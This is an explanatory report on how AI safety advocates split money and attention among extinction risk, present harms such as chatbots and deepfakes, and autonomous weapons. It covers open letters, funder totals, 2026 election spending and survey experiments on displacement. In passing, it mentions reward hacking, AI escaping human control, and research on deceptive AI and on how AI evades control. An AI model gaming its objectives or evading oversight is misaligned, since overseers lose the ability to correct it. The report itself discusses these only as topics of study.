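# Extinction, everyday harms or military uses: how AI safety advocates divide their effort, and the arguments over the choice

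## The three agendas and what is being divided among them

AI safety advocacy is the effort by researchers, campaigners, funders and officials to get companies and governments to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. The worst outcomes they fear are existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. AI is also already doing harm. Lawmakers have linked chatbots to teenage suicides, and armies have begun to use AI in finding targets. Advocates who want rules for AI can start with any of these problems, but time and money spent on one are not available for the others.

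The extinction agenda aims to stop developers from building systems that humans could not control. Its bluntest demand is a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The best-known version of this demand is a short statement from October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the statement, reported in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* that almost 65,000 people signed in the first weeks. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, from opposite sides of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The signers want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for going ahead. The statement leaves open who would judge whether either condition is met.

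The near-term agenda concerns harms that AI systems cause identifiable people now or will cause soon. These include job loss, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and chatbots that encourage self-harm. A typical demand is that companies test children's chatbots before selling them. California partly meets this demand with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, operators must assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot before release, and independent auditors must report on compliance to the state's Attorney General. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. The governor signed it on September 10, 2026, according to Brinsa's *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (2026).

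The third agenda covers military and surveillance uses, in which states use AI to select and attack targets, run operations or monitor populations. Its clearest demand is a treaty against weapons that choose human targets. *Our policies*, the platform of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, defines an autonomous weapon as one that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor readings, without an immediate human command. A person activates the weapon, but its sensor readings determine what it hits, when and where. The coalition wants to ban all such weapons that target people, even those under human control, and regulate most of the rest. Diplomats have been more cautious. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported from Geneva in November that the 128 states in the Convention on Conventional Weapons had agreed to "elaborate"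 an international instrument over two years, a word chosen because some states would not accept "negotiate".

One document can serve more than one agenda. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which about 900 people and 313 organisations have signed, calls for a ban on superintelligence and for chatbots to be tested before release "like drugs".

### Two communities with misleading names

Two research communities supply many of the ideas behind these demands, and outsiders often take them for one. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) gives the example of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, and said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

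Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, says AI safety and AI ethics differ in emphasis. The AI safety community asks what happens once AI is capable enough to compete with humanity for control. The AI ethics community works on systems already in use and on problems such as bias, privacy, deepfakes and energy consumption. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says both fields formed in the mid-2010s, when organisations began to adopt AI systems.

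The safety and ethics traditions also have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety tradition to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to a 2016 paper that recast their concerns as engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. The ethics tradition grew out of critical theory and the social study of technology. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose objective it was.

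The two communities look more separate in who writes together than in the vocabulary they use, and open hostility is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from both fields and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged and only 32 papers as radically confrontational. But a paper gets the lowest engagement mark simply for never mentioning the other field, and many technical papers have no reason to mention it, so the scoring cannot distinguish refusal to engage from irrelevance. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one community. Yet 51 per cent of researchers with at least two papers in the collection fell into a mixed category, because their work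 contained keywords from both fields.

The names "ethics" and "safety" are both too broad to distinguish the two research communities. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, so people who hold it cannot be set apart from "ethics". Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it misjudges. Bristow and colleagues add that there are more than two camps. The weapons campaign supports this, since Human Rights Watch, one of the groups that criticised the Geneva outcome, belongs to neither research community.

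The communities behind the three agendas overlap. A safety organisation may campaign about children's chatbots because it cares about the children, or because it expects a chatbot law to lead to broader controls on AI. It could make the same public demand in either case.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" bundle together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that sorting the issues by time, a popular alternative to these labels, is also confusing because the two terms combine four dimensions on which priorities differ. Capabilities refers to whether an issue concerns current AI or much more advanced systems. Impacts refers to how soon the effects on society occur. Certainty is how well people understand the issue and how much they have to speculate. Extremity is the scale of the harm. All four are matters of degree.

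Writers switch between the dimensions without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Some questions are then overlooked. For example, today's algorithms could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Because the capability is current but the impact is distant, neither camp has an obvious reason to treat the problem as its own.

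The two terms also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read Etzioni and Bostrom as disagreeing about how important and tractable it was to work on the danger now. More generally, they suspect that much of the division comes from the tension between focusing on extreme problems and focusing on well-understood ones.

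Their paper does not rate the demands described above, but its dimensions fit the underlying issues readily enough.

| Issue | Capability of the AI | When the impacts fall | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | Today's systems | Now | Cases exist; how often chatbots are the cause is less clear | Injury or death of individual users |
| A weapon selects and attacks a human target | Today's sensors and software | Now or within a few years, with precedents that may last | Technically feasible; effects on the conduct of war are open | Possibly many deaths, short of extinction |
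| A superintelligent AI escapes human control | Beyond today's systems | Disputed; permanent if it happens | Speculative; experts disagree about the likelihood | Extinction or permanent loss of control |

The weapons row fits poorly into a two-way split. Autonomous weapons are a standard example of a near-term issue, but they could cause harm on a much larger scale than in the chatbot case. Whether they are already in use is also disputed. Keaten (2026) reported for the Associated Press in August that the United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of such weapons, while the director of Stop Killer Robots said in November that armies were already deploying them.

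The label "long-term" fits superintelligence less well every year. Häggström, who would drop the term, notes that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. When an advocate calls an issue "near-term", the listener may take it to mean either "soon" or "proven". The danger from superintelligence could be close in time and still uncertain, which is awkward to explain to a legislator.

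### What is scarce

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the quarrel between the communities as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. An advocacy group has five things to allocate: money, staff, lawmakers' time, media attention and reputation.

Money is the easiest resource to move between agendas, although donors often attach conditions to it. Staff are harder to move because their skills are specialized. Someone who tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, cannot switch in a week to drafting a weapons treaty, and a child protection lawyer may have nothing to add on model testing.

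Legislative time is limited, and advocates cannot add to it. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and each one that advances needs staff work and floor time. Time was even tighter at Geneva, where any decision required the consent of every participating country and five days of talks ran into overtime.

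Media attention comes in bursts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Bristow and colleagues recall that the letter received heavy coverage and more than 30,000 signatures, but also angered researchers who thought it drew attention away from existing harms.

Unlike the other resources, reputation cannot be split among an organisation's programmes. If its forecast of catastrophe comes to look foolish, its testimony about chatbots may lose credibility too. Conversely, an official who has found its chatbot work careful may be more willing to consider the forecast.

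### Inside game, outside game and salience

Advocates can pursue any of the three agendas by two routes. One is the inside game, which means seeking change through experts, officials and companies. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) urge both communities to press Washington for more AI expertise in government, outside audits, a public system for tracking AI incidents and clear rules on who is liable for harm. A committee can write a measure such as a better incident database into a bill even if few voters would march for it.

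In the outside game, advocates apply public pressure through protest, advertising and elections. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026) announced such a campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million and advertisements in five states, including Iowa and Michigan. The campaign aimed to take the debate "out of Washington and Silicon Valley". Outside work requires mostly money and media attention, while inside work requires expertise and reputation.

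The outside game depends on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Salience differs from opinion, which is what people answer when a pollster raises the subject. The organisers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters in which 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The four-point gap is too small to base a strategy on. Neither figure shows whether the same people would put AI ahead of prices or health care when they vote, which is what a politician weighing a bill wants to know.

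### The questions on which the choice turns

Some of the disagreement over agendas is about values, for example whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people not yet born. Some is about how likely AI is to escape control, which Bristow and colleagues think is arguably at the root of the divide. But two advocates who agree on both points can still draw up opposite budgets, because they hold different beliefs about cause and effect:

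- Do attention and money for AI problems come from a fixed pool, so that one agenda's gain is another's loss, or does concern about one risk spill over to the rest? Häggström sets out both models.
- Which themes move people to do something, such as write to a representative or change their vote?
- Does a warning of extinction cost an advocate credibility with officials, and would silence cost more if the danger later became plain?
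- Does a law on children's chatbots lead legislators on to duties for every developer of advanced AI, or does it satisfy the demand for action and end it?
- When safety advocates ally with unions, churches or parents' groups, who ends up writing the demands?
- Would a treaty on autonomous weapons build institutions that could also restrain superintelligence, and how much of the experience with nuclear and biological weapons carries over to software?
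- Can governments that buy AI for war and surveillance be trusted to police it?
- Does a group with a small budget achieve more by committing to one agenda or by spreading its bets?

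## Where the effort has gone since 2015

Nobody keeps a single account of how AI safety advocates divide their effort among the three agendas, but open letters, funders' published totals and US election filings each give part of the answer. Open letters show what the organisers thought prominent people would agree to. Grant totals come closer to the real allocation, but funders rarely sort them by type of harm. Election filings list exact sums and the candidates involved, but not the arguments in the advertisements. Together, these records show that advocates funded research until about 2022, warned elites in 2023, took up state bills in 2024 and began campaigning among the public in 2025.

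### Four open letters

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention extinction or recommend new laws. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The total later passed 11,000. The request was mild enough to attract people who disagreed about the danger, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and Oren Etzioni, who publicly disputed Bostrom's warnings a year later.

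The January 2015 letter laid the groundwork for efforts to prevent extinction, but it did not exclude everyday harms or military uses. Stop Killer Robots noted at the time that the attached research document included legal and ethical questions about autonomous weapons. The institute organised a separate letter on those weapons that July. Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants to carry out the research programme in the January letter.

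In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on developers to pause work for six months on "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed at the launch, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI.

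The letter justified the pause with a mixture of harms, asking whether machines should flood the news with propaganda, automate all the jobs, or one day outnumber and replace people. Its references for AI's "profound risks" include both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a central text of the AI ethics community, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It also called for watermarks on AI output, outside audits and liability for harm, all of which would help with both deepfakes and runaway systems. But its main demand, the pause, belonged to the extinction agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirmed that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so it would have done nothing about the harms those systems were causing.

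Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction alone. It said that reducing this risk "should be a global priority", and compared it with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to make the number of worried experts common knowledge. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also signed. Kasirzadeh later co-wrote the study of how seldom safety and ethics papers engage with each other.

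The extinction statement called for no specific action, which helps explain how the heads of three rival labs could all sign it. It was also unusual in naming a single risk. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led group, proposed three US policies that they presented as a response to both current and future harms. In February 2024 the institute joined The Elders, a group of former statesmen, in a letter that listed ungoverned AI alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

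The October 2025 statement on superintelligence combined the strongest demand with the widest set of reasons. It called for a prohibition, which puts it squarely in the extinction agenda. But *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which set out the Future of Life Institute's case, listed economic displacement first, followed by lost freedoms, eroded dignity and national security, with human extinction last. The signers were similarly varied, including evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. More than 134,000 people have now signed. Institute staff listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signers, but not the chief executives who had signed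 in 2023.

None of the four letters made a demand about military or surveillance uses, but this is weak evidence of neglect because campaigners on weapons had their own letters and diplomatic forum. Signing a letter is also free and commits nobody's budget. Some signatures may not be genuine. The institute admitted in its 2023 FAQs that pranksters had added false names to the pause letter, and that real signers did not all agree with it fully. The letters are better evidence of how organisers traded off the strength of a demand against the kind of people who would sign it.

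### Research grants dwarf the rest

The largest published sums come from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March 2026, the chief executive had warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

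Older totals are less certain. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, repeats an outside estimate that Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety from 2017 to 2024, or 12 per cent of all its giving. The funder's own figure for 2024 alone is half that amount, so the two counts may define "AI safety" differently.

Most of the money that can be traced to a purpose went to research and to training researchers. According to the chief executive's letter, the field was so small in the early years that the funder mainly paid for talent pipelines and early-stage research centres. A 2019 grant of $250,000 went to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that now takes around 100 scholars at a time. Technical safety research alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the yearly totals above include those sums, its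 share rose from 27 to 45 per cent.

The big grants of 2026 continue the pattern. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to draw top mathematicians into safety research. These four grants total over $300 million, and none is for a campaign about children's chatbots or autonomous weapons. However, Coefficient Giving chose them as highlights, so they may not be typical.

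No published figure divides Coefficient Giving's money among the three agendas. Its total covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", categories that do not correspond to types of harm. Research on why a model deceives its users, for example, could serve the extinction agenda and also improve a chatbot on sale today. The extinction agenda probably motivates most of the spending, since the funder justifies its urgency by saying that AI could transform the world within a few years. Calculating an exact percentage for near-term harms or military uses would require classifying the grants one by one.

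The Future of Life Institute raises money and spends it on campaigns. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. That would be $1.2 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The institute's advertising campaign, at up to $8 million, is less than one per cent of Coefficient Giving's expected total. These figures cover single programmes and exclude the time of the institute's more than 35 staff.

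The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists its grants by recipient. Anyone sorting them by agenda would have to guess how recipients with several programmes spent their general support.

Money is also no longer the tightest constraint at the top of the field. Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main thing limiting its work. A funder short of staff time may prefer a few very large grants to many small ones, and established research organisations can absorb large grants more easily than a new parents' group can.

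### From officials to the public

Advocates had some success with governments in 2023 and 2024. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insider advocacy with Britain's AI Security Institute, transparency rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 advocates also turned to state legislatures. California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse and failures, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, later co-wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on frontier developers.

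Many of these gains did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and European officials moved to weaken and delay parts of the AI Act. In August 2025, technology investors announced a political fund of more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. The case for recruiting large numbers of ordinary people looked stronger against opponents with that much money.

Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025, aiming their protests at AI labs instead of governments. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked for years on the mathematics of alignment, published a popular book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, began paying for videos by established YouTube creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own channel had drawn just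 over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million.

As advocates reached out to more people, they also began to talk about more subjects. A Berkeley fellowship for content creators required 60 per cent of their output during the programme to concern AI's effects on society, and work on either job losses or catastrophe counted. By March 2026 safety groups were signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* with labour unions and a conservative think tank.

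### The 2026 elections

Federal law requires super PACs to report what they spend for or against each candidate, so spending figures for the 2026 US elections are unusually exact. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Two super PAC networks led the fight over AI. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wanted light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stronger safeguards.

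Much of Public First's money came from Anthropic, a frontier AI company, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Industry-side super PACs have accused the safety community of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic over its competitors.

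The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. The same analysis puts the two networks' spending on all primaries at $50.7 million, so this one House race accounted for about two-fifths of that.

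It is hard to say who won. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The policy writer Anton Leicht is less positive. He argues in *The Flood* that AI money makes every race it enters a race about AI, and that this has led congressional leaders to encourage their members to take no position.

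By the third-quarter filings in October, the industry's network was in trouble. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter, though it still had more than $20 million after spending $28.4 million since its launch. Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested, Hashim and Irwin reported, and $200,000 of the network's money had gone to a congressman who was co-sponsoring an "AI Kill Switch Act". Newer groups on the other side were raising and spending more. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in donations, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First put another $3 million into a super PAC that supported Wiener's run for Congress.

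The groups that election trackers call "pro-safety" outspent the industry on candidates, by Gage's count $44.4 million to $27.9 million. (Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.) People who fear extinction spent only part of the $44.4 million. Public First's backers think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage classes as populist, object mainly to who controls AI, and draw on teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors. Gage finds that the AI ethics community spent nothing on candidates.

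Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered in November. In the costliest, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. The Democrats supported by Public First, including Wiener, won, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. The two populist groups together opposed ten candidates, one of whom both targeted, and all ten lost.

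It is hard to tell from these records what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the populists' ten targets were Republicans, so Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from the general swing. Win rates can also mislead when a group picks safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups had the same incentive to pick safe seats, and up to late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to the analysis that Bot Mutiny summarised.

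The filings also do not cover everything that nonprofits such as Public First's spend on persuasion. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly formed Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. Gage could find only $3.2 million of the South Carolina spending in federal records.

### What the advertisements were about

Candidates' most visible AI theme was data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that opposition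 to data centres had helped to shape key races. Disputes over building data centres are a near-term issue, but the safety community's own letters had hardly mentioned them.

Safety groups did not always advertise about safety either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan in 2026. She and Representative Jay Obernolte had published a draft bill that would write the most ambitious state rules for frontier developers into federal law and, in exchange, override, or preempt, many state laws on AI development. Leicht, who liked the draft, says the advertisements did not mention its safety merits. The group instead attacked preemption by linking it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

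Extinction did come up in the campaign. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and described AI as "the existential crisis of our time". His Republican opponent lost in November. But El-Sayed's platform is not evidence of how much anyone spent to advertise the idea.

### Where the organisations stand now

Eight of the organisations in this history differ more in their methods than in their view of the worst case. The table lists each one's current agenda and the reason its staff or an observer has given for it.

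| Organisation | Agendas pursued now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | All three: a ban on superintelligence, a project with Florida on harm from AI companions, a treaty on autonomous weapons | The problems "are not mutually exclusive challenges" (Future of Life Institute) |
| Center for AI Safety | Extinction; in November 2026 it also organised a statement against Anthropic | People find the most severe risks hard to raise (Center for AI Safety, on its 2023 statement) |
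| ControlAI | Extinction, through paid videos for a mass audience | A "massive awareness gap with the public" (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
| PauseAI US | Extinction; it welcomes members with any worry about AI if they accept its proposals | A pause is already popular, and the group's job is to turn that into action (Transformer) |
| Palisade Research | Extinction: research on how AI can evade human control, and public explanation of it | Research is now plentiful, but the field lacks communicators (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
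| Public First | Extinction, through binding rules for frontier labs and support for candidates | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, and both parties must own the issue (Gage) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Frontier safety, with near-term harms prominent in its advertising | It expects a better deal later and needs allies who oppose preemption (Leicht's interpretation) |
| Guardrails Alliance | Near-term harms and the power of AI companies | To make the industry's money "politically toxic" (Gage) |

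The Future of Life Institute is the only one of the eight organisations with a programme on weapons. The evidence for the organisations' reasons varies in quality. Leicht, a critic of Americans for Responsible Innovation, infers its reasons from its conduct, and the Center for AI Safety gave its reason in 2023, before AI became an election issue. PauseAI US lets newcomers bring any worry they like but keeps its demand the same, which is unusual for a growing movement. Felix de Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that he wants to avoid what happened to climate change in the United States, where the cause grew and then split along party lines.

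## Whether attention to extinction takes attention from present harms

Since 2023 many critics of the extinction agenda have objected to the warnings themselves, because they think the warnings leave less attention and money for harms that AI is already causing. This displacement claim is a chain of smaller claims. Warnings of extinction attract press coverage, which affects what politicians, funders and researchers think is important. Because their time and money are limited, they then do less about problems such as surveillance, bias and job loss, which end up with weaker rules and fewer people working on them. Any of these steps could fail. For instance, newspapers might cover extinction heavily while legislators kept writing bills about deepfakes.

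### What the critics claim

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how attention to extinction could take attention from present harms. Three Canadian academics and a Google vice president wrote it in reply to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that funders and academics also have to choose their priorities. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a dramatic subject can draw everyone in at once. Rules written with a rogue superintelligence in mind may then fit other problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of models might help to keep an AI from spreading beyond human control, but could also make the industry less transparent and harder to open to competition. Richards and colleagues think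 that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms but that "the converse is not true", though they give no data for this asymmetry.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, made a milder objection on the day the statement came out. They accepted that extreme risks belong in the conversation but wrote that these "should not dominate it", because other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They also worried that the rules proposed by the industry leaders who signed the statement would cement those leaders' power.

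In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to longtermism, which they define as the view that the far-future effects of an action should dominate decisions. If an advocate multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a near-infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. They accept that work on present and future risks could in theory inform each other, but think this is not possible when one framework "is designed to override the other". Their objection applies only to advocates who reason this way. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years can fear for the eight billion people now living without counting future generations.

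The complaint is still common. In a November 2026 interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he had "1,000 other things" to worry about that were already going to happen, starting with jobs. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that warnings about existential risk divert policy attention and funding.

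These critics are talking about the public, legislatures, funders and companies. A person can become more worried about both extinction and present harms, but a committee with one free hearing date cannot hold a separate hearing on each. Evidence about one group therefore does not settle the question for the others, and the best evidence so far concerns the public.

### Three experiments on public concern

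In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

Each participant in the three main treatment groups saw five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read only about AI as an existential threat, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

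Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI is of causing each one, how likely it is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also reported P values adjusted to correct for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

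As intended, the existential headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, and both increases remained significant after the adjustment. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 points did not remain significant. If the displacement claim is right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows the ratings for immediate harms.

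| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
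| Impact if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects, a rise in concern, is clearly significant. Critics could point to the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed the threshold for significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, although that study had no British participants. In every group, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated the impact of the two about equally.

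These results are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline about extinction makes people care less about deepfakes. But a participant can give both risks a nine on a rating scale, and none of the three measures forces a choice between them. The first two studies also collected rankings, which do force a choice, but the article's test of displacement uses the ratings. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of coverage. Hoes described the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

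The researchers also measured whether participants would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article gives results only for the three ratings. Those ratings show what people worry about, but not what they would do for a campaign.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the three critics who objected on the day of the extinction statement, responded to the paper that he had been wrong to think attention to extinction would distract from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished effects on individual opinion from effects on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither fear had come true. He said the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

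### Laws, searches, followers and grants

The evidence on institutions is older and weaker. Much of it comes from a late 2023 study that looked for displacement in policy, web searches, social media followers, grants, and the history of environmentalism. Its author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety community than to the ethics community, considered none of these lines of evidence conclusive alone.

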